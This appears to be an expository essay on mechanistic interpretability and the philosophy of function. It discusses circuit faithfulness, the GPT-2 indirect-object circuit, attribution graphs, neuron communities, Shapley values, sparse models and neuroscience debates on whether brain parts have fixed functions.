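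Suppose a network contains two separate chains of nodes, A and B, and scores 1 if at least one chain works and 0 otherwise. A researcher who finds only A has a perfectly faithful circuit, because F(A) and F(M) are both 1. But the circuit is incomplete, because if K is the whole of A, removing K leaves the circuit with a score of 0 while the network still scores 1 through B. The circuit containing both chains is complete. It is also minimal, because removing any node from A lowers the score from 1 to 0 once B is in K, even though it changes nothing while B is working. Under this definition, a node can be necessary even if the network has a backup for it.

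### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues applied these tests to GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. They measured the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. This difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

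A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that together do something like this. They worked backwards from the output with *path patching*, which replaces what one head sends along a particular route with what it sends for a sentence containing three unrelated names. The main groups of heads, in the order in which information passes through them, are:

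- Duplicate Token Heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and pass on a signal that the name has occurred before.
- S-Inhibition Heads (S stands for the subject, John) act at the end of the sentence. They pick up this signal and make the next group attend less to "John".
- Name Mover Heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The evidence for the Name Movers is the most direct. They gave "Mary" 59% of their attention on average. When Wang and colleagues simulated what these heads would write if they attended only to a given name, that name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

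The S-Inhibition Heads support the group view. Their output reduces attention to "John" only because the Name Movers use it in choosing where to attend, so any description of their function has to mention another group. The circuit also contains induction heads, which in other settings continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Here the S-Inhibition Heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to where "John" first occurred, so someone who knew induction heads only from other settings would have been wrong about their role in this task.

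The 26-head circuit scored within 0.46 of the whole model, or 87% of its performance. A smaller version with fewer heads was more faithful, scoring within 0.1, but it failed the completeness test when the researchers knocked out random sets or whole groups of heads, which the 26-head circuit passed. Both versions failed when the researchers searched for the most damaging sets. One such set produced a gap of 3.09 between the 26-head circuit and the model, almost as large as the model's original score.

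#### Backup heads and opposing heads

The heads missing from the smaller version of the circuit are the hardest to assign functions to. Wang and colleagues expected the model to fail when they knocked out all three Name Movers, but its score fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. The researchers called the eight with the largest effect Backup Name Movers. Before the knockout, four of the eight behaved much like Name Movers. The others did various things, and one seemed to copy the subject of the clause.

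Most of these heads can be left out of an explanation of how the undamaged model finds "Mary", but they are needed to explain how it keeps finding it after damage, and Cummins's theory allows functions relative to that ability as well. A spare tyre has the function of replacing a flat one even if its owner never has a puncture. Wang and colleagues guess, without having tested it, that the backups exist because of dropout, a training technique that switches off random units so that the network can't rely on any one of them. If they are right, a selected-effect theorist might agree that taking over is what the backups are for.

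Two further heads lower the score of whichever name they attend to, and so make "Mary" less likely. For this task alone, they are a hindrance. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being overconfident, since training penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If so, they would have a function relative to the model's ability to give sensible probabilities, but none relative to its ability to find the indirect object.

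The circuit covers only attention heads. The model could not do the task when every MLP after the first layer's was knocked out, so the MLPs contribute something that the circuit doesn't explain. The result also concerns sentences built from 15 templates. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary a second time, the model chose "John" 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. They had predicted this weakness from the circuit's reliance on duplicated names, which is good evidence that the circuit describes something real, though they admit that someone could have found such examples without it, given enough effort.

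### Attribution graphs

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic have since traced circuits made of dictionary features, one prompt at a time, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and replaced its MLP neurons with a cross-layer transcoder of 30 million features. On each prompt, they kept the original model's attention patterns and added "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder got wrong. An *attribution graph* shows how this replacement model computes its answer to one prompt. Its nodes include the active features, and its edges show how strongly one node influences another. The researchers deleted nodes and edges with little influence, then grouped features with related meanings by hand into "supernodes".

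Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin or identified the state first. The graph contained both routes. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for the word "capital" to activate features that promote the output "Austin".

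Lindsey and colleagues tested this on the original model by setting a supernode's features to a negative multiple of their normal activity. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those that promote naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

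The swap is the strongest evidence that the Texas supernode has the function of passing on which state is in question. If the Texas features had only accompanied the answer, replacing them should not have produced the capital of a different state. But the experiment changed the supernode as a whole, so it doesn't show what each feature contributes. Swaps with places that are not US states sometimes required stronger interventions. As with other forms of steering, the suppressed features took negative values, which they never have normally.

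Attribution graphs describe the replacement model, and Lindsey and colleagues treat them as hypotheses about the real model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. An indirect influence in a graph may not exist in the real model. They report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are among the successes.

### Neuron communities

Wang et al. and Lindsey et al. began with a prompt or task that a person had chosen. Shilov et al. think this approach assumes that a model divides its work the way humans do. They instead searched for groups of neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses together on many prompts, then studied what each group does.

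They ran the model on ten million prompts, mostly web text, Wikipedia articles and mathematics. On each prompt, they scored every MLP neuron by

a = |h × ∂ log p(ŷ) / ∂h|

where h is the neuron's activation and ŷ is the model's most likely next token. This is a quick estimate of how much the prediction would change without the neuron. They kept the top five neurons in each layer and linked pairs of neurons that made the list together far more often than chance would predict. An algorithm then divided the resulting graph into tightly connected groups, or *communities*. They repeated this at six levels of fineness and kept communities of at most 128 neurons.

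Ten million further prompts served for testing. A community explains a prompt, in their sense, if some set of its layers passes all of these tests:

- Ablating the community's neurons in those layers changes the prediction, with a KL divergence of at least 0.7.
- Ablating nearly all the MLP neurons in those layers also changes it by at least 0.7, which shows that the layers matter for this prompt.
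- Ablating nearly all of them except the community leaves the prediction almost unchanged, with a divergence of at most 0.2.

The word "nearly" covers 17 neurons that were important on more than a fifth of all prompts, which the tests always left on.

Communities explained 10.3% of the test prompts. In a smaller run with one million prompts, they explained 9.94%, well above the chance baseline of 2.91% from communities whose neurons were shuffled within each layer. A prompt can count as explained when a community accounts for the MLP contribution of only one layer. When Shilov and colleagues required at least four layers, coverage was 8.7%, and for twelve layers it was 3.3%.

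The remaining prompts may depend on computations spread over many neurons, or the method may have missed small groups. It covers only the last token, so it can't find groups whose neurons act at different positions. It also puts each neuron in only one community at each level of fineness, even if the neuron takes part in several mechanisms.

Many communities do small jobs, such as completing common phrases like "each other". A language model sorted a large sample of communities and put 42.3% in this class. It put only 2.9% in a class for grammar, but those accounted for 15.3% of the prompts that the sorted communities explained.

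#### The "an" group and the copying group

The best-studied community is the group of six neurons, spread over six layers, for words that follow "an". Of the 20,339 test prompts that this community explained, 99.7% ended in the article "an". To check that it also works on "an" in general, Shilov and colleagues collected 8,000 prompts ending in that word without regard to the community, and got these results:

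| Intervention in the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 |
| Remove all MLP neurons except four that are always important | 3.15 |
| Keep only the six neurons and those four | 0.053 |

Ten of the 86,016 MLP neurons in the six layers account for nearly all of the model's performance on these prompts. Without the community of six neurons, the model's top continuation of "Diagnostic services play an" changes from "essential" to "crucial". Removing only these six neurons does more damage than removing almost all the neurons, perhaps because the remaining neurons then promote words such as "crucial" unopposed. Some prompts are exceptions, such as "to give you an", where the set phrase makes "example" likely even without the community.

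Removing any single member made almost no difference. Shilov and colleagues ablated every possible combination of members on 100 prompts, and the results seem to them to show redundant voting, in which several neurons push the prediction the same way and a few of them are enough. The members don't contribute equally. Removing the neurons in layers 14 and 5 gave a mean divergence of 0.65, and also removing the one in layer 12 raised it to 2.20.

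The copying group, which is organised differently, contains seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 and helps the model repeat a name from earlier in the text. In a prompt about malware that disguises itself as a file called "Delta.exe", the model normally predicts "Delta" when the file comes up again. Without the group, it predicts "location". Removing only one of the seven, a neuron in layer 23, raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. This neuron may still depend on the other six, or on attention heads that fetch the name, so the result doesn't show that it copies names by itself.

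### What a redundant member does

The six neurons in the "an" group together have a large effect, although removing any one of them changes nothing. The lack of change when the layer 14 neuron is removed therefore doesn't show that it has no function, and the same applies to the other five.

The layer 14 neuron comes close to having the group's whole function, because it does most of the job with the other five switched off. But the three neurons left after removing those in layers 14, 5 and 12 don't do the job even together, so none of them can have the whole function.

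A third answer is that the members share the function. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players, puts a number on each share. Let v(S) be the score when only the members in S are working. The share of member i in a group of n is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

summed over every set S that doesn't contain i. This is the average amount that member i adds when the members join one at a time, over all possible orders. In the "an" group, we can let v be the reduction in divergence. By itself, the layer 14 neuron lowers the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68, so it adds 3.88 when it joins first, and almost nothing when it joins last. It comes first in a sixth of the orders, which by itself gives it 0.65 of the 4.50 that the six neurons have to share. Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 subsets, which is enough to calculate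 every member's value exactly.

However, the Shapley value can be the same for members of groups that work very differently. Suppose two groups of six both score 1 when complete, but one needs only a single working member to score 1, while the other scores 0 unless all six are working. Every member of both groups has a Shapley value of 1/6.

| | Any member is enough | Every member is needed |
|---|---|---|
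| Loss from removing one member | 0 | 1 |
| Score of one member alone | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each member | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Each member gets the same share in both groups, even though only one group has members that can do the job alone. So a Shapley value is better read as a measure of a part's importance than as a description of its function. For example, a calculator's power cord would get a large share of the credit for addition, although its function is to supply power.

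The Shapley value is a useful measure of importance because it accounts for combinations of parts that single ablations miss. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) estimated Shapley values for the 256 experts, or blocks of neurons, in the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral 8x7B. It ranked the experts by their contribution to arithmetic, then removed them in order while the model solved school maths problems. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts lowered accuracy from about 65% by 14 points, about as much as removing a single high-ranked one. With the top 40 removed, the model solved none of the problems. Removing the lowest-ranked expert slightly improved accuracy, so a part's Shapley value can also be negative.

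The "an" group supports the group view less strongly than the indirect-object circuit does, even though its members depend on one another for their measured effects. If the voting interpretation is right, each neuron does roughly what the group does, only less strongly, and its job can be described without mentioning the others. Explaining the group as a sum of similar votes is like explaining the noise of the circulatory system as a sum of smaller noises, which Cummins thought a poor kind of analysis. In the indirect-object circuit, the Duplicate Token Heads and the Name Movers do different things, and the circuit finds "Mary" because of how they are arranged. Shilov and colleagues expect some communities to be circuits of this kind, with neurons that carry out successive steps, but they haven't yet mapped the steps.

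### Consistency and specificity

Removing a circuit can ruin a model's performance on a task even if the circuit isn't specific to that task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore asked whether circuits are specific to their tasks and whether they are consistent, meaning that the same parts appear across examples of a task. They studied five models on six tasks, including addition, logic, indirect objects and school science questions.

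For each example, they used an automatic method to pick the 10% of parts that mattered most. The task's circuit consisted of the parts picked in at least half of the examples. They did this with whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and again with single MLP neurons. To measure specificity, they compared the accuracy lost on a task after ablating its own circuit with the average loss after ablating the other tasks' circuits. The difference is the specificity gap. The results for one of their two selection methods were:

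| | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Specificity gap | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of components are consistent across examples but hardly specific to a task, so calling one "the addition circuit" would be misleading in most cases. In one Llama model, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Neuron circuits were specific but differed from one example to the next. Both patterns had exceptions. Ablating the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, whereas ablating the neuron circuit for indirect objects didn't reduce accuracy on that task at all.

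If a circuit lacks specificity because tasks share components, those components can still have a function, just as the heart supports both running and digestion. Li and Subramani consider this possibility and suggest that shared components deserve study in their own right. A claim about such a component's function should therefore name something more general than the task.

The low consistency of neuron circuits is more of a problem for the idea that a behaviour has a fixed group of neurons behind it. One reply is that tasks defined by humans may be the wrong unit. "School science questions" covers many different computations, and we shouldn't expect the same neurons in all of them. Communities such as the "an" group recur across thousands of prompts because Shilov and colleagues used the neurons to define the category. Circuit size may also matter. Ten per cent of the neurons in these models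 is more than 20,000, and most of them probably contribute very little, so which ones are included may vary almost at random. But Li and Subramani found neuron circuits much less consistent than component circuits at every size they tried, down to 1%.

The circuit found also depended heavily on the method. For the same task, two automatic methods found component circuits with an overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical. Under one of these methods, the circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. A claim that a head belongs to the circuit for a task should therefore state the method used to find that circuit.

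### How the score depends on the ablation

A circuit's faithfulness also depends on what replaces the parts outside it. In the toy network, the dog picture scores 7. Suppose a researcher proposes that unit 1 alone is the circuit for recognising dogs. Replacing unit 2 with zero gives a score of 6, a gap of 1. Replacing it with its average over the dog and the rug, which is 1, gives a score of 7, so the circuit seems perfect. Including the car in the average gives 6.67. Unit 2 carries the information that the picture shows something furry, and averaging over furry things preserves that information.

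Wang and colleagues studied a task in which every sentence repeats a name, and the circuit is supposed to detect the repetition. Replacing activity with its average over those sentences would have preserved the information that some name occurs twice, so they averaged over sentences with three different names instead. They also found that replacing activity with zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the normal average.

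Li and Subramani cite 2024 work by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showing that standard measures of circuit quality can be fragile in this way. The scores are still meaningful, and readers who know what the replacement was can tell what a score measures. A circuit scored against three-name sentences explains how the model tells which name to choose, given that it is choosing a name, while a circuit scored against random text would have to explain more. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with averages instead of zeros and reached the same conclusions.

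### Circuits in weight-sparse models

Circuits are hard to isolate in ordinary networks largely because almost every part connects to every other. To make them easier to find, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code with most of their weights fixed at zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they trained a mask that replaced the activity of as many nodes as possible with an average while the rest of the model still did the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with a similar overall prediction error.

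One circuit closes a string of text in a program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, then copies the mark's type to the end of the string. This circuit illustrates the group view because the two neurons do different jobs and neither could close a string alone. Ablating only these 12 nodes severely damaged performance.

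Another circuit detects whether the current position in the text is inside a nested list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close the brackets wrongly, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

A critic then repeated the basic experiment with sparse models trained on simple stories, and confirmed that the circuits were usually smaller and looked interpretable. But the critic also used the same pruning technique on a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, and found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The corresponding real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

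Pruning can produce an ability that the full network doesn't have, because choosing which nodes to switch off is a kind of training. Suppose that after a man's name, one unit adds 5 to the score for "is" and another subtracts 5. The two cancel, so the network doesn't favour "is". If pruning switches off the second unit, what remains looks like a circuit for saying "is" after men's names.

This example would fail the faithfulness test, because the intact network fails the nonsense task and the circuit doesn't, but a subtler case would pass. The critic pruned a model on sentences in which the right pronoun, "him" or "her", referred to the first of two people, always a man and a woman. A circuit can succeed on these sentences by detecting the second person's gender and giving the opposite pronoun. When both people had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun 81% of the time,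 but many of the pruned circuits almost never did. They had matched the model's answers on the original sentences by a method the model wasn't using. In other circuits, single nodes had different roles than in the original model. One, for example, distinguished questions from statements only in the pruned model.

These results count against the pruning method more than against sparse models, as the critic acknowledged. The critic had also replaced nodes with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Using zero gave smaller circuits, but the critic later thought that averages might have been more faithful. Gao and colleagues had warned that their ablations were an imperfect test. A stricter test would switch off many different selections of the nodes outside the circuit, chosen either at random or to make the circuit fail. If the circuit is responsible for the behavior,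 it should keep working whichever outside nodes are on. The bracket circuit already has other support, because the researchers' prediction came true in the unpruned model.

### From a circuit's parts to their functions

Even a correct circuit diagram leaves open which function each part has, a problem neuroscientists have long faced. Mace describes experiments on the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. Researchers marked the cells that were active while mice explored one place, then reactivated those cells while shocking the mice somewhere else. The mice later froze in the first place, although they had not been shocked there. The researchers concluded that the cells store memories, largely because earlier work had already located memory storage in the dentate gyrus. According to Mace, at least six proposed functions fit the result, including two incompatible ones: storing a memory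 and merely pointing to one stored in the cortex.

Mace prefers what she calls subtractive analysis, in which researchers start with a few candidate functions and vary the experiment to separate them. In one study, inhibiting the dentate gyrus during recall did not stop mice from fearing the place where they had received shocks, but it did reduce their fear if they had previously visited a similar, harmless place. This suggests the region helps mice tell similar places apart. But researchers can only test candidates they thought of, and Mace considers the choice of candidates partly arbitrary.

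Another obstacle she names is that neuroscientists can't hold the rest of a brain circuit fixed while they change one part. Anyone with a network's weights can do this, and Wang and colleagues used it to test whether the Duplicate Token Heads and induction heads pass on *which* name was repeated or *where* it first appeared. Replacing the heads' output with output from sentences that had different names in the same positions had less than 8% of the effect of disrupting the S-Inhibition Heads, while changing the position signal had at least 88% of that effect. So the heads pass on a position, which the label "Duplicate Token" doesn't suggest. Wang and colleagues did not have time to check in the weights how the heads detect a repetition, or whether the position comes from the model's encoding of word order.

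## One part with several functions

Induction heads usually continue a pattern from earlier in the text, but in the indirect-object circuit other heads use their output to find where a name first occurred. If both descriptions are right, one part has two functions. Polysemantic neurons may also have several functions, since neither theory of function limits a part to one. Polysemanticity alone therefore doesn't show that neurons are the wrong parts to assign functions to, though people often conclude this.

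On Cummins's theory, a part has a function relative to the capacity under analysis, so a part that contributes to two capacities has two functions. If the toy network also had an output for rugs, unit 2, which copies the fur input, could contribute to both the rug score and the dog score. The selected-effect theory also allows a part to have several functions. The polar bear's coat is both white and warm. If both properties helped ancestral bears survive, camouflage and warmth are both functions of the coat, while its weight is still a by-product. Rathkopf (2013), in *Localization and Intrinsic Function*, mentions Michael Anderson's hypothesis that brain areas developed for one job and took on others later in evolution. An area with that history could have several different selected-effect functions.

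Polysemanticity is therefore a good argument against "one neuron, one function", but not against the claim that neurons have functions. It is still hard to tell when a list of functions explains anything. Philosophers of neuroscience have argued about this for years, mostly using brain areas as examples.

### Functions tied to a task

Neuroscientists often describe a brain area in terms of the task they used to study it. Rathkopf calls a function "task-bound" if its description has to mention a behavioural task from a particular kind of experiment. His main example is the hippocampus. By 1984 a specialist could list 20 theories of what it does. Some researchers had rats look for a platform hidden under cloudy water, and concluded that the hippocampus maps space. Others found that rats with hippocampal damage didn't freeze when in danger, and concluded that it inhibits behaviour.

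These theories contradict one another if the hippocampus has only one function. If it has several, we could keep all the theories and assign each to its own kind of task. But researchers can always invent another task, so any finite list of functions may turn out to be incomplete.

A long list of functions also lacks the brevity that makes some functional explanations useful. Myelin, the fatty sheath around many nerve fibres, speeds up signals by creating short local circuits. This one function explains both why the sheath insulates and why it has regular gaps. A list of twenty tasks doesn't explain the structure of the hippocampus in this way. A more general description, such as "predicts sequences", doesn't help either, because some neuroscientists say the same of the whole brain.

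Rathkopf proposes describing a brain area by what it does to signals, in the form "area A transforms signal S in manner W". The system containing the area is then a circuit inside the brain, and the description doesn't need to mention behaviour. According to one theory he cites, the hippocampus associates input patterns that are too dissimilar for other regions to link.

An artificial neuron's weights and nonlinearity specify exactly how it transforms its input, whatever the task, and they differ from one neuron to the next. But a list of thousands of weights is no more compact than a long list of the neuron's tasks. To explain how the neuron helps the network recognise cats, we still have to find out which inputs activate it and how later layers use its output.

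### Functions that change with context

Burnston, in *Getting over Atomism*, doubts that each part of the brain has a single function. He uses "atomism" for the view that we should specify each part's function with little reference to the rest of the system, then explain the system by combining these functions. Some philosophers argue that brains are too interconnected for this, and that we therefore can't explain them by dividing them into parts. Burnston agrees that brains are too interconnected for atomism, but he thinks we can still explain them by dividing them into parts. On his view, which he calls contextualism, a part's function can change with the context. We can still divide the brain into functional parts if we can say what each part does within a given context, and if different parts change in different ways between contexts.

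His main example is area MT, a region of the visual cortex that neuroscientists long thought was for detecting motion. MT cells also respond to depth. Their activity predicts how far away a monkey will judge something to be, and stimulating them electrically changes that judgement. Since 94% of the cells respond to both motion and depth, researchers can't divide the area into motion cells and depth cells. Burnston also sees no good single description that covers both jobs and still distinguishes MT from other visual areas. This is a strong objection to Rathkopf's proposal too, because a transformation general enough to cover everything MT does may be too general to explain MT.

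Burnston also describes an experiment by Canolty and colleagues, who recorded the same motor cortex cells in monkeys during two tasks: reaching for a target and moving a cursor through an electrode in the brain. The timing of each cell's firing depended on the electrical rhythm around it. This dependence differed between the tasks but was repeatable within each, so a measurable change accompanied the cells' change of function.

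The most serious worry about contextualism is that it might leave us with what Burnston calls "a hodgepodge of single cases". If a part's function can change with the context, a finding in one context may tell us nothing about the next. Burnston replies that many changes of context make no difference, and that researchers can find out which ones do. For example, MT represents depth whether or not the object is moving. His reply seems right, but it means that we can rely on a contextual claim only to the extent that we know which contexts it covers.

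Appealing to context also risks a regress, because something has to set the context, and something else has to set that. Burnston accepts that this could be a real problem in some systems and thinks only research can settle whether it is. In a trained network the regress at least ends, because the input and the weights determine every activation.

### Abilities that stay the same

Barack's *Context and Neural Function* (2024) takes a position between the two. Barack borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. A speaker who makes a slip still knows the language, and MT likewise keeps its ability to signal motion while the animal looks at a still scene. MT therefore has both functions in every context, and the context determines which it performs.

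Burnston had already responded to a similar suggestion by arguing that MT's contribution to behaviour is what it actually does on a given occasion. Barack answers that neuroscientists also want explanations that hold over many occasions, including some when the part fails to do its job.

The nucleus accumbens, a region involved in desire and fear, is a harder case for Barack. Reynolds and Berridge injected this region in rats with a drug that disrupts excitatory signals, then put the rats in a quiet, home-like environment or a noisy one. At some sites, the same activity accompanied eating and drinking in the quiet environment and fearful behaviour in the noisy one. If such a site has both functions in every context, its function is to produce desire or dread. To make the problem as hard as possible, Barack treats dread as simply the opposite of desire. The site's function is then to produce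 desire or its opposite, which is uninformative because it is true whatever the site does.

His solution is to distinguish the context the part is in from the context that belongs to the function. He uses the philosopher Colin Klein's example of a piston, which compresses fuel and air when a car accelerates but can also slow the car down by compressing air. Even while the car is accelerating, the piston has the function of compressing air during braking. In the same way, a site in the nucleus accumbens always has the function of producing desire in quiet places and dread in noisy ones.

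A critic could say that this makes constancy too easy to establish, because any function that varies becomes constant once we write the context into its description. But on Barack's view, a part can still lose a function when a change removes the ability itself. For example, the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, helps to direct eye movements. It would lose that function if it were disconnected from the nerves that move the eyes, whatever context we added to the description.

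In a neural network, the weights normally stay the same from one input to the next, so a neuron's abilities stay the same too, while its contribution varies. Further training or pruning can change its abilities. The node that distinguished questions from statements only in a pruned model gained that ability when pruning removed some of its neighbours, so what it did in the pruned model is not evidence about its function in the original network.

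Barack and Burnston would probably agree about almost everything MT does, but they disagree about whether to call its functions constant. Both need a way to tell contexts apart.

### Splitting a neuron's weights

One way to keep one function per part is to choose smaller parts. Neuroscientists have done this with V4, another visual area, by dividing it into a section for colour and a section for shape. An artificial neuron contains no smaller units, but it has lists of weights, and we can write each list as a sum of several others.

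Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, use this idea in a method called ROTATE, which finds the pieces from a language model's weights without running the model on any text. A language model scores each possible next token with a dot product, and the same calculation works on a neuron's weight vector w:

z = wU

Here U is the matrix of token vectors, and z contains one score for each token in the vocabulary. If w is the neuron's output vector, a high score means that the neuron promotes that token.

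Neurons that other researchers had already linked to a single concept tend to give extreme scores to a few tokens and scores near the average to the rest. A statistic called kurtosis measures this:

Kurt(z) = average of ((zᵢ − μ)/σ)⁴ − 3

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores. It is zero for a bell curve and large when a few extreme values dominate. In two language models, the median single-concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% and 95% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers.

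ROTATE therefore looks for a direction v that is close to w but has high kurtosis. It reflects w in a randomly chosen plane, then adjusts the plane to minimize

L = −λ log(1 + Kurt(vU)) + 1 − cos(v, w)

The first term rewards directions that concentrate on a few tokens, and the rest of the formula penalizes directions that point away from w. After finding a direction, the method hides the tokens with the most extreme scores and searches again, so the next direction has to involve other tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues ran up to 50 rounds for each weight vector and called the resulting directions vocabulary channels.

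They tested the channels on 100 neurons from each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. For each neuron, they took the 1,000 pieces of text that activated it most and matched each one with the channel that fitted it best. Then they removed one channel from the weights:

w′ = w − (w · v) v

Suppose a neuron's input weights are (1, 1), where the first input is 1 for a cat and the second is 1 for a car. The neuron's activation is 1 for either a cat or a car. Removing the channel v = (1, 0) leaves the weights (0, 1), so the neuron still responds to cars but no longer to cats.

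The real neurons behaved similarly. Removing the matched channel pushed the neuron's activation towards zero on that channel's texts, while removing a different channel barely changed it. The first result partly follows from how channels are matched to texts, because the channel that fits a text best usually supplies much of the activation. The second result is more informative, since it shows that the channels respond to mostly different things.

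Avrahamy and colleagues also gave a language model a text and five channel descriptions, four of them from other neurons. The model picked the right description 49–60% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 36–49% when the descriptions came from SAE features. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. In a smaller test on one Gemma layer, runs from different random starting points found nearly the same channels.

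So the neuron's input weights divide into meaningful pieces, and different texts activate different ones. The output vector can also be divided into channels. When the researchers removed one channel and had the model put the vector into words, that channel's words fell by 87–90%, and the words of other channels weren't suppressed. But in normal operation the neuron adds its whole output vector every time it fires, so it can't use one output channel without the others.

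In the example with weights (1, 1), the cat channel explains why the neuron fires for a cat, but no later part of the network receives that channel's share separately. Splitting the weights therefore lets us describe what activates a neuron better, without giving each piece a separate effect on the rest of the network. The number of channels isn't a count of the neuron's functions, because it depends on when the search stops.

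### When "cats or cars" explains something

If a neuron's activation alone doesn't distinguish between the possible reasons it fired, later layers must get the context from something else. A contextual function claim has the form "in context C, this part does F". Such a claim is empty if we can identify C only by seeing that the part did F, as in "this neuron detects cats whenever it is acting as a cat detector". We should therefore accept a contextual claim only if we can specify the context without checking whether the part did F.

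The examples from neuroscience meet this condition, because an experimenter knows which task a monkey is doing, or which environment a rat is in, without recording from the brain. A driver also knows that she is braking without looking at the pistons.

The claim that InceptionV1's neuron 4e:55 detects cats in pictures of cats and cars in pictures of cars meets the condition too, since we can sort the pictures without looking at the neuron. But that claim only describes when the neuron responds. To have two causal-role functions, the neuron must also contribute to two different things, and this depends on what the next layer does with its activity. Let n be the activity of a neuron that responds to cats and cars, and suppose the next layer contains

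cat = ReLU(n + fur − 1)
car = ReLU(n + wheels − 1)

where "fur" and "wheels" are the activities of two other neurons in the same layer as n.

| Picture | n | fur | wheels | cat | car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rug | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bicycle | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron n has two functions here. When there is fur, it separates cats from rugs, and when there are wheels, it separates cars from bicycles. Setting n to zero removes the cat score from the cat picture and the car score from the car picture. The fur and wheels neurons determine the context, and a researcher can read their activity before computing the next layer.

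Unlike a list of responses, the claim also predicts that the network will detect a cat as well as a car when a car has furry seat covers, because all three neurons are active. A researcher could test whether 4e:55 works like this by ablating it on pictures of cats and cars and checking whether its effect on later neurons depends on which other neurons are active.

If no later neuron used n to recognise cars, "detects cats or cars" would correctly list what n responds to, but only its response to cats would belong in an explanation of what the network can do. If a later neuron used n alone, for instance to lower the score for "landscape", "cats or cars" would describe a single function, because that score should fall for both cats and cars.

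In Cammarata's revised account, the neuron detects cats and cars by a V shape they share, so "cats or car fronts" would be shorthand for one property. Rathkopf's complaint about endless lists supports this kind of account, because "cats or car fronts" needs a new entry for every other thing that excites the neuron.

Even if that account is right, the neuron could still have two functions. Barack points out that the same neurons in the superior colliculus signal a location in the visual field both for moving the eyes and for shifting attention. He treats these as two functions because they serve different goals. A neuron that always detects V shapes could likewise help one later neuron recognise cats and another recognise cars.

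## How the units compare on the same tests

Researchers have mostly tested neurons, directions, features and circuits in separate experiments, on different models and tasks, so the results are hard to compare. Since 2025 several groups have put different kinds of unit through the same test. Some of these tests favour units that explain a behaviour with few parts, some favour units that predict something about the text, and others favour units that let a researcher control the output. A unit that scores best on a test may still lack the function its label suggests.

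### Explaining a behaviour with few parts

Arora and colleagues claim that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, based on tests of subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", and after "The parent" the reverse. They used four sentence patterns, some with a second noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each pattern, they used 300 pairs of sentences to build a circuit and 40 more to test it. The two sentences in a pair differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural.

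One comparison scored every candidate part by its influence on the model's preference between two verb forms, and kept the highest-scoring parts as the circuit. It then checked that the preference survived when everything outside the circuit was set to its average value, and that it disappeared when the parts in the circuit were set to theirs. A type of unit does better if its circuit needs fewer parts to pass both checks.

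Earlier comparisons treated the coordinates of the MLP's output as its neurons, and these did far worse than SAE features. But an MLP computes its neurons' activations with a nonlinearity, then multiplies them by another matrix, the down-projection, to write them into the residual stream. Suppose a neuron with activation 2 has the output weights (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5). It contributes one number before the down-projection and four after it, (1, −1, 1, −1), so a circuit built from output coordinates needs four parts to include that one neuron. When Arora and colleagues measured the activations before the down-projection, their circuits shrank by a factor of about 100, as the privileged-basis argument predicts.

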